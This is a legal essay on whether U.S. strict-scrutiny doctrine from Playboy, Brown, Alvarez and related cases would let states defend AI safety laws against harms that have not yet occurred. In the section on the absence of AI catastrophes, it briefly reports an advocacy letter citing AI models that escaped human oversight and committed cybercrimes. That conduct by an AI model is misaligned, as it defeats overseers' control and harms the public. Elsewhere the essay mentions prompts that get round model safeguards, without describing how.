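# Strict scrutiny's actual-problem and direct-causation requirements applied to AI harms that have not yet happened

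## The constitutional test and the AI laws it might reach

Strict scrutiny is the test U.S. courts apply to most laws that restrict speech because of its subject or message. A government defending such a law must prove that it has a compelling reason, such as preventing deaths, and that the law restricts no more speech than that reason requires. The Supreme Court has used this test, or something very close to it, to strike down laws on sexually explicit cable channels, violent video games and lies about military medals. Laws on advanced AI raise a difficulty that those cases did not, because the harms that most worry the laws' sponsors, such as a pandemic engineered with a chatbot's help, have not happened yet.

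### What the Free Speech Clause forbids

The First Amendment's Free Speech Clause provides that "Congress shall make no law … abridging the freedom of speech." It binds state and federal governments, but not private companies. So a company that trains its chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents raises no constitutional issue, but a statute ordering it to do so might. Listeners also have rights under the clause. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) explain in *Intentionally Unintentional* that a right to say anything would mean little if the government could stop everyone else from hearing it.

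How strictly a court reviews a speech law depends mostly on whether the law is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based law applies to speech because of its subject or message. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) classify a state ban on cannabis images in public service announcements as content-based, and a state ban on all televised public service announcements after 10 p.m. as content-neutral. Courts distrust content-based laws more because such laws let officials choose which ideas people may hear and leave speakers no other way to express theirs. The law professor Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, contrasts a ban on punk rock, which applies wherever and whenever a band plays, with a noise limit, which still allows daytime concerts.

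Content-based laws face strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is "narrowly tailored" to it, meaning roughly that it restricts the speech that causes the problem and little else. A law can also fail for restricting too little, if it leaves alone much of the speech that causes the same harm. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, write that laws rarely survive strict scrutiny. Salib is a little more hopeful, and cites a count of federal decisions in which a fair number of laws survived.

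Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny. The government's interest need only be important, and the law may burden more speech than necessary, but not substantially more. The line between strict and intermediate scrutiny can move. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites.

Under both tests, a developer who sues must first show that the law restricts speech. The government then carries the burden of proof, and it loses if the evidence leaves the court unsure. That evidence, called the record, consists of the studies, testimony and findings that the legislature had when it voted, plus anything the government adds in court. Three Supreme Court decisions, *Playboy*, *Brown* and *Alvarez*, set out what the government must prove with this record when a law restricts speech because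 of its content, starting with an "actual problem".

### Three kinds of AI safety law

Lawmakers have three main ways to regulate the most capable AI models, which the statutes call frontier models. They can limit what a model may output, require official approval before release, or make the developer disclose what it knows about the risks. So far the states have mostly chosen disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, all built around transparency, incident reports and safety frameworks, which are developers' published plans for handling catastrophic risks. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the three laws' start dates. Congress has enacted nothing comparable, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals as of 4 December.

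| Law or proposal | Main requirements | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Public safety frameworks and risk disclosures | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027; registration already open |
| Illinois SB 315 | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports | Starts in 2027 |
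| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent evaluations and a federal power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Proposal in Congress |
| MONITOR Act | Federal approval before release | Proposal in Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, a power to block release | Discussion draft |

Of these measures, a limit on outputs is the most likely to draw strict scrutiny, provided that outputs count as speech. Salib reasons that forbidden instructions for making a toxin can be told from permitted instructions for making bubble bath only by their content. A narrow ban, for instance on instructions for the nerve agent VX, might survive. But users keep finding prompts that get round safeguards, which are measures such as refusals and output filters meant to stop a deployed model from giving dangerous help. A regulator who wants a margin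 of safety would therefore also have to act when a model explains how to make tear gas or rat poison. That margin makes the law more useful but, on Salib's reading of the cases, harder to defend as narrowly tailored.

It is less clear how courts would treat a requirement for approval before release. A prior restraint is an official order that stops speech before it happens, and courts presume such orders invalid. Atkinson and colleagues think a licence for AI models may fall under that rule. Mark and Scher are more optimistic about licensing, which they would treat as an administrative prior restraint. Such a restraint can stand if the scheme has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and if the government must justify each refusal.

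Much then depends on what the licensing office tests. It would rely on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as answer expert virology questions or break into a test network. Mark and Scher would like courts to see these as checks on dangerous conduct, which would make the scheme content-neutral. But they concede a "legitimate chance" that a court would disagree, because the tests mostly work by reading the text that a model produces. The SAFE AI Act draft has the same problem, and it could effectively become a limit on output if its safety standards list things a model must never write. Another part of the draft, which would let a federal body limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or what goes into building them, looks constitutionally safer because such limits do not obviously depend on what any model says.

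Disclosure laws have the best chance of avoiding strict scrutiny, though their odds have worsened. Strict scrutiny is the starting point because a government that makes a company publish something dictates the content of speech. States usually escape it by arguing that the speech is commercial. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe two easier Supreme Court tests for commercial speech. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures if they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and do not unduly burden the company. Under *Central Hudson*, a form of intermediate scrutiny, the rule must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

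The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has been narrowing that escape from strict scrutiny. It applied that test to a law that made social media companies report how they moderate hate speech, misinformation and similar topics, and to another that made online services report the risks their products pose to children and the steps they take against them. The child-safety law looks uncomfortably similar to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since a safety framework is also a company's account of risks and precautions. California's lawyers could answer that help with a biological weapon is a far less contested harm than "harmful content", but they would have to persuade the court.

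xAI is challenging another California disclosure law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. The judge found that the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied *Central Hudson*. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse that ruling, and that the court had published no decision by 28 November. Even a clear win for California would not settle whether SB 53 is constitutional, because describing a dataset involves much less judgment than assessing catastrophic risk.

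### Whether outputs and weights are speech

All of this assumes that AI models involve protected speech. The Supreme Court has not ruled on that, and scholars disagree.

Salib argues that AI outputs are nobody's protected speech. A video game designer builds a game to express something in particular, but a chatbot's maker wants it to produce text on nearly anything, including facts about the western corn rootworm that no engineer at the company knows. Outputs are not the users' speech either, because users ask questions to read something they had not already thought. The model itself has no constitutional rights. Salib would therefore treat outputs as something people listen to or as a tool for speaking, and courts review limits on those under intermediate scrutiny or less.

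Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein made a similar case about weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's output, in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. No human writes the weights or can read them. The article responded to objections to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have restricted the release of models that could help someone cause mass casualties. It would have affected open-weight models most, because anyone can download, run and modify their parameters, so developers cannot keep safeguards on them. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein say that such a law regulates what weights do, and that weights generally express nothing. They accept that a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government would be unconstitutional.

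The best argument on the other side rests on the listener's right to receive speech. In *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) relies on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court held that the post office could not require an American to request communist propaganda from China before delivering it. Barthold reasons that if people have a right to receive a foreign adversary's pamphlets, they also have a right to receive a chatbot's answers. Barthold also compares a company's choices about training data and guardrails to a newspaper's editorial decisions. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal trial judge wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech. The case later settled.

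Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that the First Amendment protects a model's weights because they encode a vast body of writing that people selected. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive. Paradis thinks it matters little that nobody can read raw weights, since nobody can read the etchings on a CD-ROM either. On this view, even a cap on a language model's size would face strict scrutiny, while the algorithms that run the model would mostly face intermediate scrutiny because they are instructions. Mark and Scher take nearly the opposite view. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not weights, and to treat text that a person makes with a model as that person's speech.

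Salib's account fits how the systems work, and he has a reply to Barthold, which is that laws burdening a right to listen to an unprotected speaker face only a weaker test. But the listener cases are old and broad, and a legislature would be rash to count on winning this argument. The analysis from here on assumes, for argument's sake, that the legislature has lost it and strict scrutiny applies. Even a state that persuaded a court to apply intermediate scrutiny would need some of the same evidence because, as Atkinson and colleagues point out, courts have required the government to show harms that are real and not merely conjectural under that test too.

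### A harm that has not happened yet

In New York's law, a "catastrophic risk" is a significant, foreseeable danger that a frontier model will play a substantial part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does over $1 billion in property damage. Such an incident could result from expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

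As of early December 2026, the public record contains no mass-casualty event enabled by AI. The evidence is indirect but fairly good. Mark and Scher, who favor strong regulation, wrote in September 2025 that there had been no demonstration of AI destruction. A year later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined more than a dozen other organizations in a letter urging Senate leaders to adopt binding safety standards. The signatories cited that summer's incidents involving multiple AI agents, whistleblowers' accounts, and models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. They cited no mass-casualty attack or accident, and it is hard to believe they would have left one out. Future evidence may be harder to see. New York will start collecting incident reports in January, but Bot Mutiny notes that the state's public records law will not cover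 them.

Governments usually regulate after a disaster. Mark and Scher recall that the 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon led to the creation of the Federal Aviation Administration, and they worry that a similar response to AI may come too late. Courts have their own reason for caution when speech is at stake. Barthold lists earlier panics over dime novels, films, radio dramas, comic books and video games, and expects the fear of chatbots to look just as overblown in time.

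A government that wants to act before a catastrophe occurs would have to build its record from other evidence. It could offer capability evaluations, recorded misuse of existing models, experts' risk estimates and uplift studies, which are experiments that measure how much better people perform with an AI model than people who have only the tools otherwise available. None of this evidence documents a catastrophe that has occurred. Can a government still use it to defend a content-based AI law?

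## What Playboy, Brown and Alvarez require the government to prove

The phrase "actual problem" comes from *Playboy*, a case about cable television. In that case, and later in *Brown*, on video games, and *Alvarez*, on military medals, the justices accepted that the government had a legitimate aim. The laws failed largely because the government could not prove everything it had to, and what it failed to prove differed from case to case.

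### Signal bleed in *Playboy*

In the 1990s, cable companies scrambled their adult channels so that only paying customers could watch them. The scrambling was imperfect, and households that had not paid sometimes saw recognizable pictures or heard the sound, a fault known as signal bleed. Congress responded with Section 505 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which required cable operators to scramble their mainly sexual channels completely or show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Better scrambling was expensive, so most operators (69% in one survey) showed the channels only at night, even though households did 30 to 50% of their viewing of these channels before 10 p.m. Playboy sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the government in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group, Inc.* (2000).

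The trial court had anticipated this weakness and asked the government for more specific evidence. The government submitted an expert's spreadsheet, which estimated that 39 million homes, with 29.5 million children, could be exposed to signal bleed. Nobody had checked the estimate with surveys or field tests. According to Playboy, it also ignored programmable televisions and other devices that could remove the bleed. Otherwise the government had complaints from eighteen individuals, two city councillors, a senator and one city's officials, and the story of an eleven-year-old who came across signal bleed at a slumber party. It gave the Supreme Court videotapes, some explicit and some mostly static, without explaining how typical they were. Congress had held no hearings on Section 505, which its sponsors added as a floor amendment after a few brief statements.

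Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, found no proof of how likely a child was to see a recognizable image, how long the bleed lasted or how clear it was. He objected that the government spoke of millions of children at risk while avoiding "the true nature and extent of the risk". He also reasoned that if flickering pornography had really transfixed millions of children, there would have been more than a handful of complaints. He added that a government need not compile 10,000 pages of evidence every time, or delay in dealing with a real problem, but it must offer more than "anecdote and supposition".

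The government also had to show that a milder rule, blocking on request, would not work. Another section of the same Act already let any household have a channel blocked free of charge. Fewer than 0.5% of subscribers asked for this during the fourteen months when it was the only blocking rule in force. But the trial judges thought the low demand could equally mean that signal bleed was a minor nuisance, and they could not tell whether subscribers had heard of the offer. Kennedy called the evidence a draw at best and wrote that "the tie goes to free expression."

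Justice Stephen Breyer dissented on the same evidence. In Playboy's own survey, 75% of cable operators said their systems did not fully prevent bleed, and the parties agreed that the most basic kind of scrambling left the sound intact. Breyer took the government's figure of about 29 million children, cut it by a quarter to allow for systems that might comply, and still counted 22 million children in homes with faulty scrambling. He also asked why so many operators would give up their daytime audience over a trivial fault. Kennedy answered that a cautious operator might fear a penalty for a few seconds of bleed that would bother hardly anyone.

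Breyer seems to have had the better argument about whether signal bleed was common. But his figure of 22 million counts children who could have been exposed, and the majority wanted to know how many actually were. An AI developer could also use Kennedy's point about cautious companies. If a state cited the industry's own precautions as proof of danger, the developer could reply that companies also take precautions against lawsuits and bad publicity.

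### Violent video games in *Brown*

In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors. The industry sued before the state could enforce the ban. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court that a state must "specifically identify" an actual problem in need of solving, and that restricting speech must be "actually necessary to the solution". Two more justices voted against the law on a narrower ground.

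California acknowledged that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. It argued that it did not have to, because a legislature may predict such a link from competing psychological studies. It relied on *Turner*, a cable television case in which the Court had deferred to Congress. Scalia replied that *Turner* had applied intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law. He wrote that California's burden was much higher and that, because the state "bears the risk of uncertainty", ambiguous proof would not be enough.

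Scalia then turned to the studies, many of them by the psychologist Craig Anderson. Every court to consider this research had rejected it, and Scalia agreed with them, partly because nearly all of it was correlational, which leaves open the possibility that aggressive children simply like violent games. The measured effects were also tiny, such as children feeling more aggressive or making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. One study found that children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore", an effect that Scalia said the state had no compelling interest in preventing.

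The effects were not unique to video games either. Anderson had testified in a similar case that video games' effects were about the same size as those of violence on television, and had admitted that researchers found the same effects when children watched Bugs Bunny or the Road Runner, played Sonic the Hedgehog or looked at a picture of a gun. Because California had not restricted cartoons, Scalia also held that the law was fatally underinclusive, meaning it restricted too little.

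The complaint about correlation is the weakest of these. Breyer, who dissented again, cited experiments that randomly assigned people to play a violent or a nonviolent game, the standard way to separate cause from correlation. He also cited studies that followed young people over time. But a randomized experiment is evidence only about what it measures, and a louder noise in a laboratory is much less serious than an assault. Scalia said in passing that proof that the games made minors act aggressively "would at least be a beginning". He seems to have wanted evidence that the games caused a harm serious enough to justify the law, and better statistics would not have supplied it.

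Scalia also doubted that the law would achieve much. The industry already rated its games and encouraged shops not to sell the most violent ones to children. By 2009, according to the Federal Trade Commission, only about 20% of those under 17 could buy a game rated "mature". Scalia wrote that the government has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point by which its goals are advanced". Breyer pointed out that the figure was nearly 50% at one large chain and that a survey five years earlier had found nearly 70% of 13- to 16-year-olds able to buy such games. He expected the industry to police itself less once the threat of regulation had passed. The same dispute could easily arise over an AI law that requires what the leading developers already do voluntarily.

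Justice Samuel Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the result but not the reasoning. Alito would have decided the case solely on the ground that the law's definition of a violent game was too vague. He criticized the majority for assuming that a new technology was much like an old one, when its effects on society might "become apparent only with time" and legislators might understand them better than judges. He described vests that would let players feel what happens to their characters, and compared someone reading about the axe murder in *Crime and Punishment* with a player who raises the axe, brings it down and hears the victim cry out. He worried that the majority was demanding evidence "that may not be realistically obtainable given the nature of the phenomenon".

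That worry applies with more force to AI catastrophes than to video games, since nobody can run an experiment in which the outcome is a pandemic. But Alito did not say that California had proved its case. Scalia replied for the majority that the studies were about the new technology and failed to justify the law "with the degree of certitude that strict scrutiny requires". Alito had said he was not sure whether video games differed from other media in a way that mattered, and Scalia treated that doubt as a reason for the state to lose. A legislature that restricts speech about, or produced by, a poorly understood technology therefore gets no allowance for the technology's novelty.

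Breyer would have upheld the law. He too applied strict scrutiny, but he weighed the burden on speech against the likely benefit, and he thought the burden modest because a parent could still buy the game. He conceded that he lacked the expertise to say which researchers were right. But professional bodies with that expertise, including the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Psychological Association, had warned that violent games could harm children, and Breyer would have deferred to a legislature with that kind of support. He attached two long lists of articles, one for each side. Scalia answered that most of this research was outside the record, and that he did not see how it could help California if Breyer could not say whether the favorable studies were right.

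Justice Clarence Thomas also dissented, but he argued that the Constitution gives nobody a right to speak to children without going through their parents. In all, five justices found California's evidence inadequate, one found it adequate, and three did not decide the question.

### False medals in *Alvarez*

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a California water district board, falsely claimed at a public meeting that he was a retired marine and held the Congressional Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act of 2005, which made it a crime to lie about receiving a military decoration and allowed up to a year in prison if the lie was about the Medal of Honor. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), six U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to strike down the Act but disagreed on why.

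Kennedy wrote for himself, Roberts and two other justices. He accepted that protecting the integrity of the Medal of Honor was a compelling interest, but he required a "direct causal link between the restriction imposed and the injury to be prevented." The government had argued that it was common sense that false claims tend to dilute the value of military awards. Kennedy replied that it had pointed to no evidence that the public thought less of the awards because of people like Alvarez. He noted that people had ridiculed Alvarez online and that a fellow board member had called for his resignation. He also suggested that an online list of Medal holders would expose liars without imprisoning anyone.

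There was plenty of evidence that people lied about receiving military medals. Alito, dissenting with Scalia and Thomas, reported that more than 600 Virginians had falsely claimed the Medal of Honor in a single year, although the country had awarded it only 3,476 times since 1861. In a Library of Congress oral history project, 24 of the 49 people who said they had received the Medal had not. In one region, twelve men had defrauded the Department of Veterans Affairs of more than $1.4 million. But the government lacked evidence that the lies reduced public respect for the medals. Alito was willing to infer that they did, comparing them to cheap copies of luxury watches, which make the real thing seem more common than it is.

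Breyer and Justice Elena Kagan, who joined his opinion, cast the other two votes against the Act. Breyer applied intermediate scrutiny because lies about easily checked facts are unlikely to contribute much to public debate. He still found the Act unconstitutional because it covered boasting at home or in a bar, where a lie may hurt nobody. He suggested that Congress could require proof that a lie had caused specific harm, or focus on the lies and settings most likely to cause it. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2012) took this to mean that a narrower law might be constitutional. Congress passed one the following year. It covers fraudulent claims made to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit, according to Middle Tennessee State University's article *United States v. Alvarez*.

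Kennedy's opinion in *Alvarez* had four of nine votes, so its reasoning does not bind lower courts as a majority's would. They must still follow the result, so they cannot enforce the 2005 Act. The Court said in *Marks v. United States* (1977) that when no rationale has five votes, the holding is the position of the justices who agreed with the result on the narrowest grounds. In *Alvarez* that is most plausibly Breyer's opinion, because it would leave more room for future laws than Kennedy's. A judge hearing a challenge to an AI law could therefore treat Kennedy's "direct causal link" sentence as persuasive rather than binding.

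This helps a state less than it might seem, because nearly everyone on the Court considers a speech restriction's likely benefit. The five-justice majority in *Brown* had already required that a restriction be actually necessary to solve the problem. The majority in *Playboy* quoted an earlier commercial speech case, which said that a restriction must "in fact alleviate" the harm "to a material degree". Breyer's test in *Alvarez* included the extent to which a law will tend to achieve its objectives. Only the strength of the link between a restriction and its benefit is open to argument.

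### Three separate things to prove

The cases require proof of an actual problem, proof that the restricted speech causes it (the speech-to-harm link), and proof that the restriction would reduce it (the restriction-to-benefit link). The two links are easy to confuse, and Kennedy came close to confusing them in *Alvarez*. He cited *Brown* for the required link between the restriction and the injury, but Scalia had been discussing a link between games and harm to minors. The first gap Kennedy found in the government's case also concerned the speech-to-harm link, since it was about how the lies affected public opinion.

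| | *Playboy* | *Brown* | *Alvarez* (plurality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual problem | Not proved: no measure of how many children saw or heard anything | Not proved: the claimed harm depended on the studies | Lying was common, but no evidence that respect for medals had fallen |
| Speech-to-harm link | Not the main dispute | Not proved: the state conceded that it had no direct link, and the measured effects were small | Not proved: the government relied on common sense |
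| Restriction-to-benefit link | Not proved: well-publicized free blocking might have worked as well | Doubtful: voluntary ratings already did much of the work | Not proved: ridicule and a public list might have been enough |

In *Playboy*, the Court gave little attention to whether the speech caused harm, because Kennedy did not rule out that a graphic image could hurt a young child. The government lost because it had not shown how often children saw such images. In an AI case, by contrast, a state might prove conclusively that millions of people use a capable model and still have trouble proving that its answers bring anyone closer to a weapon.

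*Alvarez* offers the clearest test of a restriction's benefit, which is whether it helps in the cases where the alternatives fail. The government argued that the public could not expose every liar, because some military records had been lost. Kennedy answered that without records prosecutors would struggle to convict those liars too, so the Act would do little good in those cases. Similarly, if a state defends an AI law by arguing that developers' voluntary safeguards miss the most determined attackers, it will have to show that the law would stop some of them.

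### Uncertainty counts against the government

Courts normally presume that a statute is constitutional, but they presume that content-based speech laws are unconstitutional. In *Playboy*, Kennedy reasoned that if the government had the benefit of the doubt, courts would uphold some laws that silence dissent, which he thought was a worse mistake than striking down valid laws.

The cases are less clear about how much proof is enough. Taken literally, a rule that the government loses ties matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced, so a government with slightly stronger evidence would win. Scalia's reference to "certitude" in *Brown* sounds more demanding. Neither opinion sets a numerical threshold, and a cautious legislature would prepare for the harder standard.

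The size of a risk can also be known when individual outcomes are not. A fire insurer cannot say which houses will burn down next year, but it can prove fairly well how many will. A government that could prove a risk that well would not obviously be offering the "ambiguous proof" that Scalia rejected. He objected that the research left open whether violent games did any serious harm at all.

Catastrophic AI misuse is harder to prove than fires because there are no past cases to count. The dispute over cable blocking in *Playboy* suggests how a court might react. Suppose a state has to explain why nobody has yet used an AI model to kill large numbers of people. Safeguards may have stopped those who tried, or models may not help much with the hardest parts of such an attack. If the evidence fitted both explanations equally well, a court following *Playboy* would have to decide the point against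 the state, even if the judge found the first explanation more frightening.

### Whether the harm must already have happened

None of the opinions explicitly requires harm to occur before a government may act. But "actual problem" has two possible meanings, and the choice between them could decide an AI case.

On the occurrence reading, "actual" means the opposite of "potential", so the government must show harm that is already happening. *Playboy* gives this reading some support. Kennedy agreed with the trial court in discounting a figure for homes that could have been exposed, and endorsed its finding that the government had no evidence of how many were "actually exposed". He treated the small number of complaints as a sign that the problem was small. In *Brown*, Scalia described a problem "in need of solving" and did not let California fill the gap in its evidence with a prediction. If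 this reading is right, a content-based law aimed solely at AI catastrophes fails the actual-problem requirement until a catastrophe occurs, even if test results are alarming. A state could defend such a law only by relying on lesser harms that had already happened.

On the proof reading, "actual" is the opposite of "supposed", so a risk can be an actual problem if the government proves that it exists and roughly how large it is. Kennedy's criticism of the 39 million estimate fits this reading better. He faulted the government for failing to describe the nature and extent of the risk, which would make little sense if a risk could never be an actual problem. He wanted surveys or field tests, which would have measured exposure, and did not ask for proof that signal bleed had harmed particular children. Near the end of the opinion, he wrote that if broadcasts expose children to "the real risk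 of harmful exposure", there is a problem that the government can address.

*Brown* is also compatible with reading the requirements as demands for proof. Scalia objected that the studies did not establish causation and that the effects were small and not specific to video games. He did not say California had to wait for a violent crime traceable to a game.

*Alvarez* offers weaker support. Kennedy's list of the kinds of speech that governments may restrict because of their content includes speech that presents a "grave and imminent threat", and a threat is by definition something that has not happened yet. But this exception requires imminence, and Kennedy warned that restrictions under it are the hardest to sustain. Breyer's concurrence mentions laws against false reports of terrorist attacks and other disasters. He said these laws either require foreseeable public harm or cover lies very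 likely to cause it. One of his two examples, a federal broadcasting rule, also requires actual harm.

The proof reading is better. Under the occurrence reading, a government that had measured signal bleed in every home in the country might still have had to wait for a child to be injured, and nothing Kennedy wrote suggests that. But these cases did not really raise the question of whether a government can restrict speech to prevent a kind of harm that has never occurred. Adult channels, violent games and false medal claims had all been around for years, so any harm they did had had time to appear.

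A developer could therefore accept that risks count and still distinguish *Playboy*, where the risk was that a child would come across something already on the screen. The state's best reply is that a model's dangerous abilities are also already present, and that evaluators can measure them before anyone misuses them. The comparison is reasonable but incomplete, because signal bleed required only a child in front of a television. A chemical or biological attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out and can obtain the materials, so the state would have to prove something about those people too.

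Even if the actual-problem requirement is read as a requirement of proof, the size of the problem has to match the size of the restriction. In Playboy, the Court held that the government had not shown a "pervasive, nationwide problem" that could justify a nationwide daytime ban. So a law against detailed instructions for a few weapons should require less extensive proof than one that keeps models away from whole areas of chemistry or biology.

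It is less clear how a court should treat a very small chance of a very large disaster. The majorities in *Playboy* and *Brown* set no minimum probability of harm, and they did not say whether the number of lives at stake can make up for a low probability. Breyer's weighing of harms against benefits would let a judge consider both the probability and the number of lives, but he dissented in both cases.

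## Proof by history, consensus and common sense

A few speech restrictions have survived strict scrutiny on much less evidence than the Supreme Court demanded in *Playboy* and *Brown*. In the two clearest cases, the justices relied on how many states had similar laws and on their own sense of how people behave. A state with little data about AI catastrophes would want to argue that its law should be judged like the laws in these cases.

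### Campaigning at polling places

Tennessee banned campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place entrance. Inside that zone, people could sell things or collect for charity, but they could not ask for votes or display a campaign poster. Mary Rebecca Freeman, the treasurer of a city council campaign in Nashville, challenged the law, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it 5–3 in *Burson v. Freeman* (1992).

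Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for four justices, who applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out political speech. The state's only witness explained why polling places needed special rules inside but gave no reason to ban political speech outside. Blackmun found one in history. In the 19th century, parties printed their own brightly colored ballots, so anyone who had bought a vote could watch the voter carry the right ballot to the box. Party workers staged sham fights to keep elderly and timid opponents away. Starting in 1888, American states and cities adopted an Australian system in which voters marked an official ballot in a protected space, and by 1992 all fifty states limited access to areas in or around polling places. Blackmun concluded that "a long history, a substantial consensus, and simple common sense" showed that some restricted zone was necessary.

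He also explained why Tennessee could not easily have produced better evidence. Most of these laws dated from the 1890s, before legislatures held extensive hearings on elections, and later legislatures had re-enacted them without much comment. After a century, no witness could say what elections would be like without them. Intimidation and fraud succeed because they are hard to detect. But a footnote limited this allowance to speech that threatens to interfere with the act of voting. A state that wanted to stop election-day editorials from influencing voters would still need specific findings.

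Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting with two others, wrote that the Court had "never regarded tradition as a proxy for necessity", and poll taxes had been traditional too. Campaign-free zones were introduced along with the secret ballot, which might have cured the abuses on its own. Some states kept order with zones of 50 feet or less, while Tennessee used 300 feet in twelve counties, and its own attorney general could not discern why. Stevens added that whenever courts had taken evidence on other campaign-free zones, they had found them unnecessary. He also accused Blackmun of reversing the burden of proof. Blackmun had excused the law for ignoring charity collectors because there was no evidence that they caused similar trouble, but the state had to justify treating them differently from campaigners.

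Stevens's point about the package of reforms is strong. Blackmun replied that a ballot cannot stay secret unless the law limits access to the area around the voter, but that justifies a guarded booth much better than clearing a sidewalk 100 feet away. Still, Blackmun relied on a history of widespread bribery and intimidation that had actually happened, not just on intuition.

Scalia cast the fifth vote, but he thought strict scrutiny was the wrong test because streets next to polling places had not traditionally been open to campaigning on election day. So Blackmun's reasoning, like Kennedy's in *Alvarez*, did not have a majority.

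### Public confidence in judges

Florida elects many of its judges but forbids candidates to ask for campaign money personally, though their campaign committees may. Lanell Williams-Yulee, who was running for a county court seat in the Tampa area, mailed voters a letter requesting contributions of $25 to $500 and posted it online. She lost, and the Florida Supreme Court then ordered a public reprimand and made her pay $1,860 in costs. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule 5–4 in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015).

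Roberts, writing for the majority, accepted that Florida had a compelling interest in public confidence in its judges, although that interest does not "lend itself to proof by documentary record." He called the link between solicitation and lost confidence intuitive, and noted that 30 of the 39 states that elect judges had similar rules. He also emphasized that candidates could discuss any issue with anyone and were barred only from saying "Please give me money."

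Scalia objected in dissent that the government lacked evidence. Nine states let judicial candidates ask for money, and nobody had suggested that people there trusted judges less. He also argued that the tradition against personal solicitation was short, since the American Bar Association had first advised against it in 1972. He noted that the government had lost *Alvarez* because it could not prove that lies about medals lowered public respect for them. Roberts answered only the argument about tradition, saying that history matters when a court decides whether a whole category of speech is unprotected, and nobody was claiming that about this speech.

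*Alvarez* and *Williams-Yulee* are hard to reconcile on the evidence. Both concerned the public's respect for an institution, which neither government had measured. In *Alvarez*, Roberts joined Kennedy's demand for evidence and Scalia was willing to infer the harm, but they switched sides in *Williams-Yulee* three years later. The best explanation for the different outcomes is probably the size of the restriction. Under the Stolen Valor Act, people could be imprisoned for a false boast in a bar about a military medal. Florida's rule applied only to a small group, judicial candidates, who could not personally ask for campaign money but could have their committees ask for it.

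Other states should not expect such lenient treatment. *Williams-Yulee and the Anomaly of Campaign Finance Law*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, counts this as only the third time the Court had upheld a law under strict scrutiny in a free speech case. It reports that many commentators thought the Court had greatly weakened the test. Only four justices joined the part of Roberts's opinion that adopted strict scrutiny. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg cast the fifth vote for the result but would have applied a less demanding test.

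### Evidence under easier tests

Lawyers also cite two decisions that did not apply strict scrutiny. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It, Inc.* (1995), the Court used intermediate scrutiny because lawyers' advertising is commercial speech. It voted 5–4 to uphold a rule that barred personal injury lawyers from writing to accident victims or their relatives for 30 days after the accident.

The Florida Bar submitted a 106-page summary of a two-year study, which reported that lawyers were mailing 700,000 solicitations a year in Florida, 40% of them to accident victims or survivors. In a survey of people who had received lawyers' direct mail, 27% said it had lowered their regard for the profession and the judicial process. One family had received a letter on the day of a funeral. Kennedy complained in dissent that the record contained few details about the samples and no copies of the surveys. The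 majority accepted the evidence, partly because the challengers had offered nothing in reply, and noted that governments had sometimes relied on studies and anecdotes from other places. It contrasted an earlier case in which Florida had defended a ban on accountants soliciting clients in person without any studies or anecdotes, and had lost. *Went For It* therefore helps a state only if it has some data, even if the data are imperfect.

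*Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000) is more useful to a government with little evidence. The case upheld Missouri's limits on campaign contributions, which then ranged from $275 to $1,075. Such limits need only be "closely drawn" to match a sufficiently important interest, which is an easier test than strict scrutiny. Justice David Souter wrote for six justices that the evidence a government needs will "vary up or down with the novelty and plausibility of the justification raised". The danger that large donations corrupt politicians was neither new nor implausible, so Missouri could win with a state senator's affidavit, newspaper reports, a few scandals and a referendum in which 74% of voters had supported limits.

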